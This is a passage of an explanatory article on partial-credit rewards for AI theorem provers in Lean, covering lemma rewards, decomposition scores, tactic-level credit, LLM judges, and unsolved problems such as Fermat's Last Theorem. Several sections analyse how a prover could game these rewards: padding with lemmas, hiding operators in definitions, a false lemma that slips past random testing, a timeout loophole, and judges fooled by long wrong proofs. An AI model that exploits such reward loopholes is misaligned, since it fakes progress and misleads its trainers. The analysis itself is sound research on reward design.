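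DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is therefore evidence that proved subgoals make good training data, but it provides little evidence about using them as a reward. Since lemmas are not rewarded, the model has no incentive to add unnecessary ones, but there is again no signal from problems on which every attempt fails.

The miniF2F results suggest how much the splitting contributed. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together proved 220 of the 244 validation problems while the curriculum was running. Ren and colleagues then gave the finished 671-billion-parameter model up to 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24, and it solved two more. On the separate test problems, the finished model reached 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. It had been through every stage of training, so its scores do not separate the effect of the subgoal data from that of reinforcement learning.

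In a long proof in their appendix, about the 1992 Olympiad problem described earlier, the model proves that p = 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, then proves the same three facts again under new names, and then a third time. Floris van Doorn joked on the Lean community's chat forum, "It has certainly learned how to break proofs into small steps!" A binary reward for the whole proof doesn't discourage such repetition, but a reward based on the number of accepted lemmas would have encouraged it.

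### Why the Putnam score fell from 49 to 47

PutnamBench consists of formal versions of problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for university students in the United States and Canada. The first version of the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper, from April 2025, reported 49 solutions out of 658 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. The current number is 47, though many summaries still give 49.

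George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, obtained the 49 proofs and ran them through a separate checking program. All of them passed. But when he compared the formal statements with the original problems, he found small mistakes in two that made them much easier than intended. He sent Ren's team the corrected statements, and on 3 June 2025 he announced the new total, 47 out of 657. Later work uses this figure, including *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which introduced a rival family of Lean provers. The two lost problems are failures of premise 5, since the model had correctly proved the statements in the Lean files.

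The first version credited the 7-billion-parameter model with 13 more problems, for a total of 62. That total is unreliable because some of the small model's proofs were false. Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that a bug in Lean's front end let them through, along with one false proof among the 220 on miniF2F.

Either number was a record at the time but was soon beaten. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports 86 solutions with 184 attempts per problem, from a model about a twentieth of the size. The model trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty, so splitting the target theorem is not the only way to get problems that a model can solve. It also learned to correct its mistakes using Lean's error messages. By December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 580 problems, according to Wizwand's page of collected scores, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*.

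That month another system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition before it ended, and the other four in the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system's proof for the first problem contains 23 theorems and its proof for the third contains 78. Proofs this long consist largely of lemmas, however the prover was trained, so partial credit could matter a great deal for them if a trainer could tell which lemmas were useful.

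### Counting lemmas during a search

A prover can also use proved lemmas to guide its search for a proof, without any training. *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with existing 7-billion-parameter models. The system keeps a stack of goals with the target theorem at the bottom. When the model proposes a lemma, the system puts it on top of the stack, and the model works on it until Lean confirms a proof. The model then returns to the goal below.

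Their formal objective adds up, over the steps of an attempt,

R(s, target) + λR(s, current goal)

where s is the state of the proof, R is 1 when the goal is solved and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the intermediate goals count. If a trainer used this to update a model, it would be the plain bonus of the previous section again, with the same incentive to pad.

Zimmer and colleagues use the reward only to decide which unfinished proof to extend next. Their program builds a tree of partial proofs and gives each one a value that depends on its depth and on how many proposed lemmas Lean has verified. It then adds a bonus for partial proofs it has rarely visited and picks the one with the highest score. If easy lemmas inflate a value, the program wastes some of its search on a bad branch. This does no further harm, because the model's parameters do not change and only a complete proof counts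 at the end.

Bourbaki's search helped one model much more than another. With a budget of 128 samples, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 15 PutnamBench problems by itself and 23 with the search. STP, an earlier prover of similar size, went from seven to eight, though it had needed 3,200 attempts to solve eight alone. Using DeepSeek's model together with a second prover, Bourbaki solved 26. The baseline of 15 is the number Ren and colleagues published for their small model, so it may include some of the false proofs, in which case the real gain was larger. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from counting lemmas, because the baselines wrote whole proofs in one go, whereas Bourbaki had Lean check each step and could return to an earlier one. That would help even if verified lemmas had no effect on the values.

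### Lemmas inside the training loop

Ren and colleagues split their problems before reinforcement learning began. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* (2025) instead has the model propose and prove lemmas during training, as ProD-RL did in Isabelle. The motivation is the calculation in the first section, where proving lemmas separately took far fewer attempts than writing the whole proof at once.

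The study found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to decompose proofs, and that decomposition in turn helps reinforcement learning continue past the point where training on whole proofs stalls. The proposed explanation, which is close to that of Dong and colleagues, is that the lemmas make the model's attempts more varied and provide new training problems. With 7 billion parameters, the lemma-based system was also more sample-efficient than whole-proof generation. ProD-RL's main pattern reappears here in another proof assistant, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the Isabelle archive.

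Even so, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that systems are still typically rewarded only for completed proofs. It lists several recent systems, including Hilbert and Aristotle, that split goals with `sorry`, but a system can do this during proof search without having been rewarded for lemmas in training.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) combines the two to prove a different kind of theorem, that a computer program meets its specification. A single model splits the goal into lemmas and then proves those that remain, revising its proofs in response to Lean's messages. The proving half of its training data includes only examples whose final proof the Lean kernel accepts, so these examples are sound in the same sense as ProD-RL's.

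Unlike ProD-RL, it also has a way to catch false lemmas before anyone tries to prove them. A tactic called `quickcheck` can evaluate a lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and report any counterexample. For instance, the claim that two sorting functions always agree fails as soon as the tactic finds a list on which they differ. A counterexample proves the lemma false, whereas a low estimate from ProD-RL's value function would only have lowered the weight. A lemma that passes every test may still be false or useless for the goal.

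*DreamProver* (2026) keeps the lemmas its agent has proved in a library. The prompt for a new problem lists those that might help, and the model may cite them without proving them again. A lemma's own proof doesn't show whether the lemma was worth proposing, but later use offers some evidence. If the proofs of several later theorems rely on it, it probably was, even if the attempt that first produced it failed. This evidence arrives late, though, and a lemma that is decisive for one hard theorem may never be useful again.

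Another approach is to derive the plan from what happened in the attempt. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (October 2026) trains a Lean prover on plans constructed in hindsight. Each has two levels, a coarse idea for the proof and a more detailed plan. A stronger teacher model writes the first batch, and a component of the system writes all later plans. Neither level has to be executable Lean commands, so the plans can express ideas that would be awkward to state as formal lemmas. But Lean can check only the proof that the model writes from a plan, so the plan itself has no machine-checked score.

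## Paying for proof plans and single steps

A trainer can give credit before any lemma is proved, either by scoring a plan once Lean has checked that its proposed lemmas imply the goal, or by scoring single tactics inside a failed attempt. Both methods give the model a signal on theorems it has never proved, but they may also reward work that never becomes part of a proof.

### A score for decompositions

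*Goedel-Code-Prover*, the system for verifying programs, scores plans with a fixed formula. In the paper's running example, every number in a list appears twice except one, which appears once, and the theorem says that a short program always returns the odd one out. For a goal G and proposed lemmas L₁ to L_k, the score is

S = v × r

The factor v is 1 if the plan passes two tests and 0 otherwise. Lean must accept the derivation of G, which has to use every lemma, and random testing with `quickcheck` must find no counterexample to any lemma. Without the random tests, the model could propose a contradiction, such as a list that is empty and has positive length, and derive any goal from it.

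The factor r measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It uses an operator count d, the number of logical symbols ("and", "implies", "for all") and program operations (arithmetic, list functions) in a statement. A function called LogSumExp combines the counts of the lemmas into one number:

d̄ = T × log(e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(L_k)/T))

r = 1 − d̄ / d(G), or 0 if this is negative

When the temperature T is small, d̄ is close to the largest of the counts, so the score depends almost entirely on the most complex lemma. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) ranks plans for Rocq proofs in a similar way, because the whole attempt fails if even one lemma can't be proved.

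The goal in the running example has 18 operators. The paper splits it into a lemma about the number that appears once, with 7 operators, and a lemma about all the others, with 8. If T = 1, then d̄ = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, and the score is 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54. The model gets this score before proving either lemma. Other plans for the same goal would score as follows, assuming T = 1 and that they pass the gate.

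| Operators in the proposed lemmas | Score |
|---|---|
| 18 (the goal restated) | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.538 |
| 7 and 8, plus 20 lemmas with 2 each | 0.536 |
| 7, 8 and 16 | 0.111 |

Padding a plan with extra lemmas lowers its score, because each one adds a positive term to the sum, though the drop is slight if the lemma is short. A higher temperature increases the penalty. With T = 5, the 20 short lemmas would lower the score from 0.39 to zero. The formula also gives no credit for restating the goal, so the plan for the 1992 Olympiad problem, whose fourth lemma repeated the theorem's conclusion, would score zero. ProD-RL's product of estimates discourages padding in much the same way, but it needs a trained network to judge each lemma, while this formula uses only a count.

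### Results with the score

The 8-billion-parameter model first learned by imitating about 281,000 decompositions and 151,000 lemma proofs written by larger models. It then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward for decompositions. For lemma proving, it trained on successful proofs instead of receiving a pass-or-fail reward. Such a reward is sparse, and mixing it with the dense reward for decompositions lets the decomposition updates dominate while proving stagnates.

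Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 verification tasks from three benchmarks, while the strongest rival, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8%. The paper acknowledges that these runs were not matched for compute. The rivals had 128 attempts at each task. Goedel-Code-Prover made many runs in parallel, each lasting up to 30 minutes, with up to 128 rounds of decomposition and 128 rounds of revision for each lemma. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 introductory programming tasks, it proved 68.8% with 32 runs but only 29.1% with one.

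Splitting the goals improved results much more than rewarding the splits did. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when it proved lemmas proposed by GPT-5.2 Pro, with no training on the score. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 68.8% at a budget of 32 runs, a gain of about five tasks. Across all the budgets tested, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 points. The paper calls this gain modest and notes that it comes from a single training run.

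The evidence that the score predicts success is stronger. If one picks a proved and an unproved Verina task at random, the proved one has the simpler leftover lemmas about 90% of the time. But this result compares different tasks, while a reward for plans needs the score to identify the more provable of two plans for the same goal. The comparison also uses a version of the score that does not divide by the size of the original goal, so the result may partly reflect that simple tasks are easier to prove.

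### How the score could be fooled

The weaknesses in this part follow from the formula. *Goedel-Code-Prover* does not report that its model exploited any of them.

A short statement can be very hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. By a rough count, its statement in Lean has fewer than 20 operators, about as many as the theorem about the list, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A lemma like this gets the same score as a routine one of the same length.

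Rewarding plans for reducing the number of operators can also undervalue good ones. *Goedel-Code-Prover* tests this measure on decompositions that people had written for Lean's libraries. Of 14 theorems about program correctness, nine had decompositions that reduced the operators. All ten theorems from pure mathematics, including results of Lagrange and Kronecker, scored zero because their helper lemmas were no simpler by this measure than the theorems themselves. The paper concludes that the measure suits program specifications, which unfold into many operators, but is not a general guide to mathematical plans.

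Another way to lower the count would be to hide operators in a new definition. Suppose the model defines `Good x` as the whole 18-operator property that the goal requires of x. The lemma "for all x, `Good x`" then has about two operators but is just as hard to prove as the goal. This works only if the counter doesn't look inside the definition. In the running example, it counts the list operations inside the specification but treats one of the program's own functions, `filterlist`, as a single operator, so it seems to look inside only some definitions. The prompt asks the model only for lemmas, and a trainer could reject any plan that defines something new. Zhang and colleagues include the complexity of the definitions a lemma refers to when they estimate its difficulty. They use the estimate only to decide which plan to try first, so a wrong estimate wastes search time but doesn't train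 a model to repeat the mistake.

Random testing is the weakest part of the gate, although it catches a lot. `quickcheck` found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It also refuted 47 of the 427 benchmark theorems, so the programs in those tasks did not meet their specifications. But it tries at most 1,000 random inputs, which may all miss the cases where a claim is false. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first n for which this fails is 906,150,257. Random testing can also miss false lemmas with demanding hypotheses, because only inputs that satisfy the hypotheses can refute the lemma, and few random inputs may do so.

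A false lemma does not have to be as subtle as Pólya's conjecture to defeat the gate. Here is one made up for illustration:

```lean
lemma bound (n : ℕ) : n < 10^30 := by sorry

theorem any_goal (G : Prop) : G :=
  absurd (bound (10^30)) (lt_irrefl _)
```

The lemma is that every natural number is less than 10³⁰. A tester that draws numbers of ordinary size will find no counterexample. Applying the lemma to 10³⁰ gives 10³⁰ < 10³⁰, a contradiction from which any goal follows. The derivation is valid and uses the lemma, which has only three operators. For the goal with 18 operators, the score is 1 − 3/18, or 0.83, compared with 0.54 for the honest plan. The model would receive this reward even though the lemma is false and the proof can never be finished. The same lemma would work for every other goal.

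The trained model finished more proofs than before, which suggests that it had not learned a trick of this kind in its 100 training steps. A longer run would give it more opportunity. The trainer could withhold the reward until the model has proved the lemmas. That would remove the incentive, but hard goals would again produce no signal.

### Credit for single tactics

Kim and Yun score individual tactics, which are smaller units than lemmas. Each tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error for them, because they build on a broken step.

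Kim and Yun subtract the group's pass rate from each score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. This token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, so it largely determines the strategy. They used groups of four attempts, which gives the following totals at the first token.

| Tactic | One attempt in four passes | All four fail |
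|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48 | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | −0.10 |

The right-hand column is the new part, since a group with no success would normally produce no update. All its values are negative, so the credit for a valid step is only a smaller penalty. A model therefore can't benefit from padding a failed proof with valid but pointless tactics, and Kim and Yun report that average proof length stayed stable during training.

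The rule also has a small loophole. If Lean takes longer than 15 seconds to check a proof, all the proof's tactics score 0, which is better than −0.05 or −0.1. On a theorem it never proves, the model would score best by writing proofs that exceed the time limit. Kim and Yun do not report that this happened.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had already been trained on proofs from the same source as STP-Lean's. The table gives the percentage of test problems proved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

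| Reward in training | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof reward helped in three of the four columns and made no difference in the fourth. The largest gain, 1.3 points, is about three problems out of 244. The reported standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

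Kim and Yun also trained a version of STP-Lean with a score of −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof, valid or not. On miniF2F, this version proved 58.7% of problems with 64 attempts and 57.7% with 32, compared with 59.2% and 57.1% for the version that scored valid and invalid steps differently. So most of the improvement on this benchmark did not depend on knowing which steps were valid. It may have come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, scoring valid and invalid steps the same lowered the result by about a percentage point at both attempt limits.

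### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Lean's check of a tactic works in one direction. It guarantees that if someone proves the goals that remain, the original goal is proved too. It does not guarantee that anyone can prove the goals that remain. A true statement can become a hopeless one in a single accepted step:

```lean
example : 2 = 5 ∨ 2 = 2 := by
  left
```

The goal is to prove that 2 = 5 or 2 = 2, which is true because 2 = 2. The tactic `left` commits the proof to the first half. Lean reports no error because the move is legitimate, but the goal is now 2 = 5. Under Kim and Yun's rule, `left` would get the milder penalty, and the harsher one would go to whichever tactic later failed to prove that 2 = 5.

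More often the goal remains provable but gets no closer, as with the nine equations their model derived for the 2019 Olympiad problem. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026), which proposes a learned judge for Lean steps, notes that a step can also be mathematically true but unusable for the current goal, for example because it introduces objects absent from the context.

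Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tried to get a richer reward out of Lean's record of each tactic. Their base model proved 63.1% of the miniF2F test problems in 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning with a plain success-or-failure reward raised this to 68.4%. They then tried adding each of three terms to the reward:

- A term based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%. Ji and colleagues wanted to favour short proofs, although the formula as printed adds the number of tactics, which would favour long ones.
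- A term for using powerful automatic tactics such as `linarith` gave 68.0%.
- A term for reducing the number of open goals gave 67.2%.

The best of these did about two problems better than the plain reward and the worst about three problems worse. With no clear improvement, Ji and colleagues kept the plain reward. Because the extra terms applied only to successful proofs, the experiment provides little evidence about partial credit for failures, but it does show that progress is awkward to measure from the outside. The term for open goals gives no reward for splitting one goal into two, though that is how a decomposition begins. Added terms also risk penalising a correct proof, as Yan and colleagues pointed out.

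### Asking a model to judge

Operator counts and error messages do not measure whether a step is useful, so some systems use a language model to judge this. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) trains a separate model to turn an informal proof into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas. The sketch earns +1 if it passes Lean's check, contains at least three lemmas and scores at least 0.7 from a model that judges its quality. Otherwise it earns −1. Before the judging, another model checks each lemma by informal reasoning and rejects the sketch if any lemma is invalid. The quality score depends partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the original theorem.

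The reward is the same for three lemmas as for thirty, so the model gains nothing by adding more than three. However, the reward still encourages it to reach three, even when the best plan has only one or two. The finished system proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, but this does not show how much the sketch reward contributed. The agent that proves the lemmas was trained separately, with a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else.

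*LEAP* (2026) shows more clearly what a judge adds. Its agent builds proofs from decompositions, and a language model judges each decomposition before the agent adopts it. When the researchers removed the judge, the agent failed one problem in all eight attempts. In one trace, it unfolded some definitions in a goal and then proposed a lemma that restated the original goal. This decomposition was formally correct, so the agent accepted it and repeated the same steps until its budget ran out.

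Other systems combine a language-model judge with fixed rules. *IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities, scores an unfinished proof partly by its text. It adds 0.10 if the text has changed since the last version, subtracts 0.12 if it has not, and counts new lines that begin with words such as `have` or `lemma`. The judge separately estimates how much progress the change made. The rules alone would favour padding, so the judge's estimate has to offset that.

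*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such judges can be trusted. It contains 250 pairs of answers to problems from miniF2F, each with a correct Lean proof and an incorrect alternative. Some of the alternatives differ from a correct proof by a single small change. Others have confident comments explaining the faulty reasoning, are very long, or are written in Python instead of Lean.

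The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs when it rated each proof separately. When it compared the two proofs together, it picked the correct one in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The order of the proofs affected many judges' choices. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model chose correctly in 94.9% of pairs when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first. The specialised provers did worst overall, and none scored above 24.4% on the two-order test. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training a model to write correct proofs does not teach it to spot errors.

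Long proofs were especially hard for models trained as judges. CompassJudger-14B recognised every Python answer as wrong but picked correctly in only 2% of the pairs with a long faulty proof. If a trainer rewarded plans based on such a judge's verdicts, a prover could learn to earn reward with long, polished plans even when they are wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 is from 2025, and newer models may do better. Opus 4.5 also wrote or annotated the benchmark's incorrect answers, which might have made them easier or harder for it to recognise. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark tests only whether a model can tell if a complete proof is right, which Lean can already do far more reliably. Partial credit requires judging which of two failed attempts came closer, and there is no checker to supply the right answers to that question.

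## Partial credit on problems nobody has solved

Most of the problems in the experiments so far had known proofs. A researcher can check whether a prover's lemmas for a competition problem are useful by comparing them with the official solution. An open problem has no known proof to compare them with, so nobody knows which lemmas a proof would need or how far off it is, and the statement may be false. Lean's library may also lack the definitions needed to state the problem.

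Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, shows how much the choice of reward can matter when a problem is unsolved. Its history includes two very different kinds of partial result.

### Kummer's cases and Ribet's reduction

Every n greater than 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and a solution for n gives a solution for each divisor of n. (For example, a⁶ + b⁶ = c⁶ is the same as (a²)³ + (b²)³ = (c²)³.) Fermat proved the case n = 4, which leaves the odd primes.

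Around 1850, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for many prime exponents p at once. Complex numbers make it possible to split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors. If the numbers involved factored uniquely into primes, as whole numbers do, each factor would essentially be a pth power, which leads to a contradiction. Unique factorization often fails, but Kummer found a condition on p under which the argument still works. A prime that meets this condition is called regular. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, all but 37, 59 and 67 are regular. Others later adapted Kummer's methods to irregular primes, and by 1993 mathematicians had used computers to verify the theorem for every exponent up to four million. But nobody found a way to extend these methods to all primes.

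In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from an older conjecture about elliptic curves, although his result did not prove it for any new exponent. Gerhard Frey had suggested that a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give rise to a strange elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Ribet proved that this curve could not be modular, meaning roughly that it could not correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. The older conjecture held that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, so if it was true, neither Frey's curve nor the solution could exist. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, then proved the conjecture for semistable curves, a class that includes Frey's, and published the proof in 1995.

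Ribet had in effect supplied a conditional proof. In schematic Lean, its statement would be:

```lean
theorem fermat_of_modularity
    (h : ∀ E : EllipticCurve ℚ, Semistable E → Modular E) :
    FermatLastTheorem
```

The table shows what different reward schemes would have paid for the two results in 1986.

| Reward | Kummer | Ribet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof only | 0 | 0 |
| One point per odd prime exponent below 100 | 21 | 0 |
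| One point for reducing the theorem to a different kind of statement | 0 | 1 |
| ProD-RL's weight | near 0 | near 0 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover's operator score | 0 | high or 0 |

Kummer ranks far ahead of Ribet if credit depends on the number of cases proved, but behind him if it depends on reductions. The words "a different kind of statement" matter because Kummer's theorem also reduces Fermat's Last Theorem to the same claim for irregular primes, and a trainer who rewarded any valid reduction would have to reward that too.

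The methods from the previous two sections do no better. Most number theorists in 1986, Ribet included, thought the modularity conjecture was out of reach, so if ProD-RL's estimates had followed expert opinion, the weight of the decisive step would have been close to zero. Kummer's operator score is zero because the remaining lemma is the original theorem with an extra hypothesis. Ribet's lemma looks simpler than Fermat's Last Theorem if "semistable" and "modular" are counted as single words, but it is far longer and scores zero if their definitions are counted in full.

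Counting cases can also fail to reward a general proof. Computers had already verified Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents up to four million, so a trainer who counted new cases in that range would have given Wiles's proof no credit.

Prizes were also offered for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1857, the Paris Academy of Sciences gave Kummer a prize it had offered for a full proof, although he had not found one. A prize of 100,000 marks, announced in 1908, was for a complete proof only. It drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's account of the theorem, which accompanies a new Lean proof. These attempts are like a GRPO group in which every attempt fails.

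### Reductions that pay off and reductions that don't

Ribet's reduction looks valuable partly because Wiles succeeded. In the 1980s, mathematicians also showed that another open problem, the abc conjecture, would imply Fermat's Last Theorem for all sufficiently large exponents. That reduction was valid too, but it did not lead to the proof. A trainer who rewarded reductions in 1986 would have had no reliable way to tell which of the two would lead to a proof.

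OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced in October 2026, contained an example of each outcome. The company released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians already knew that this conjecture implies two others, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, so the proof settled all three. Mathematicians working case by case had got as far as proving local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025.

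OpenAI also released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that some logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve however clever the algorithm. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that hundreds of papers had assumed it to show that other computing problems are hard. The implications proved in those papers are still valid, and a proof assistant would still accept them, but they no longer show that anything is hard. A reward for conditional results would have given credit to these papers as readily as to the ones about local smoothing.

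Kummer's cases also proved useful. The theory he began became part of the algebraic number theory that Wiles relied on, and the Lean proof uses his theorem more directly. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean formalization of the regular case covers the smaller primes. Both kinds of partial result ended up in the same formal proof, but a reward signal based on that use would have arrived about 170 years after Kummer's work and 40 after Ribet's.

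### Formal subgoals when the proof is known

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best evidence that formal subgoals can organise a very large proof. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote the complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as mathlib. Humans set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

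The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used this structure to decide what to prove next. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, or 97%. When the share used is that high, the number of accepted theorems is a fairly good measure of progress.

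But the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, so they already knew that Ribet's theorem and the other main subgoals were worth proving. The run also provides little evidence about rewards, because the agents used the checked theorems to choose their next task, and Anthropic does not describe training the model on them.

Even with a known proof to follow, the agents misjudged how long the work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from their reasoning. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan estimated that the rest of the argument for a theorem of Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. They also made the opposite mistake. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which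 the project expected to take months.

The second agent also found a shortcut that worked for Frey's curve but not for the general class of curves in the lemma. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the finished proof with the original papers and found that some of its intermediate results also cover only Frey curves. A trainer who had set the textbook theorems as milestones would therefore have required more than the proof needed, and a prover that took the shortcut might have earned no credit for it.

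Several statements the agents proposed were false. They caught these early because other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it. They could compare many of the statements with the literature, which is harder for a new lemma.

Open problems can also be difficult to state in Lean. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked the Lean community to agree on formal target statements for well-known conjectures. In the discussion that followed, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of such statements, needed more than 4,000 lines of supporting material not yet in mathlib. Myers added that a definition can have enough basic theorems about it to show that it is right, but too few to make it convenient for proving anything significant.

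The first lemmas about a new definition are mostly routine. Somebody has to prove them, and they are useful to anyone who works with the definition later. But a prover rewarded per lemma would get credit for hundreds of them before reaching the part of the problem that makes it open.

### AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle

Three systems from 2024 and 2025 choose lemmas in different ways, without a known proof to follow. Their best-known results are on Olympiad problems, which have human solutions, but the provers had to find their own.

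In *Nature* in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described AlphaProof, a prover that searches for Lean proofs one tactic at a time. During training it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it can learn from false statements too. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the search values the split by the hardest one, so adding easy subgoals cannot raise the value, much as padding cannot raise ProD-RL's product.

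For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains while working on the problem. A language model writes many variants of the target, including simpler versions, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the prover earns reward for each variant it proves or disproves. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with this method. Formal subgoals guide its search, and the variants supply training reward whether or not their proofs become part of the target's proof.

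A prover that practised on natural variants of Fermat's Last Theorem, such as Kummer's special cases, might have become very good at individual exponents without ever meeting the idea that led to the proof. That idea was the modularity of elliptic curves, which isn't a natural variant because nothing in the theorem's statement suggests it.

ByteDance's original Seed-Prover (2025), the predecessor of the version that rewards proof sketches, deals with uncertainty about lemmas by proposing many of them. In its most compute-intensive setting, it generates thousands of conjectures about a problem and tries to prove them. Those that Lean accepts go into a lemma pool, and the system selects the most promising to use in proving the main theorem, based on signs such as how often it proved them and how relevant they seem. Because training mainly rewarded complete proofs, the pool guides the search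 without rewarding the model for each lemma, and a worthless lemma uses only computing time and some space in the prompt.

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, breaks it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and tries to prove them. It then revises the plan based on which lemmas it proved. Both Seed-Prover and Aristotle proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle later proved a formal version of an open problem, Erdős Problem 124, though that statement turned out to be easier than the problem mathematicians had in mind.

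### The results of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents proved such a flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit in finite time.

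OpenAI didn't know which way the answer would go, so it gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof of smoothness and others the versions that ask for a breakdown. It also assigned easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and worked from prompts of this kind.

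Intermediate results clearly guided this search, but OpenAI does not say that they were formal. The agents reached their proof after 88 hours, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. That is the only use of Lean mentioned in the announcement, though the agents could run code, so some may have used it earlier. OpenAI also does not say what rewards the model was trained on.

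The Euler result fits neither of the rewards that scored Fermat's Last Theorem differently. It concerns different equations, so it is not a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, and it does not reduce that problem to another one. To reward it, a trainer would have had to count it as progress on a related problem and guess that the relation mattered.

A Lean proof written after an informal proof may not follow it. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If so, the theorem would still have a machine-checked proof, but Lean would not have checked the informal steps that guided the agents, so a trainer could not use the formal proof to decide which of those steps deserved credit.

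The local smoothing proof followed the same order, but in less time. According to 杨, OpenAI obtained it on 18 October and completed the Lean version the next day. The key was a new auxiliary differential equation. 杨's account does not mention any use of formal lemmas during the search or in training.

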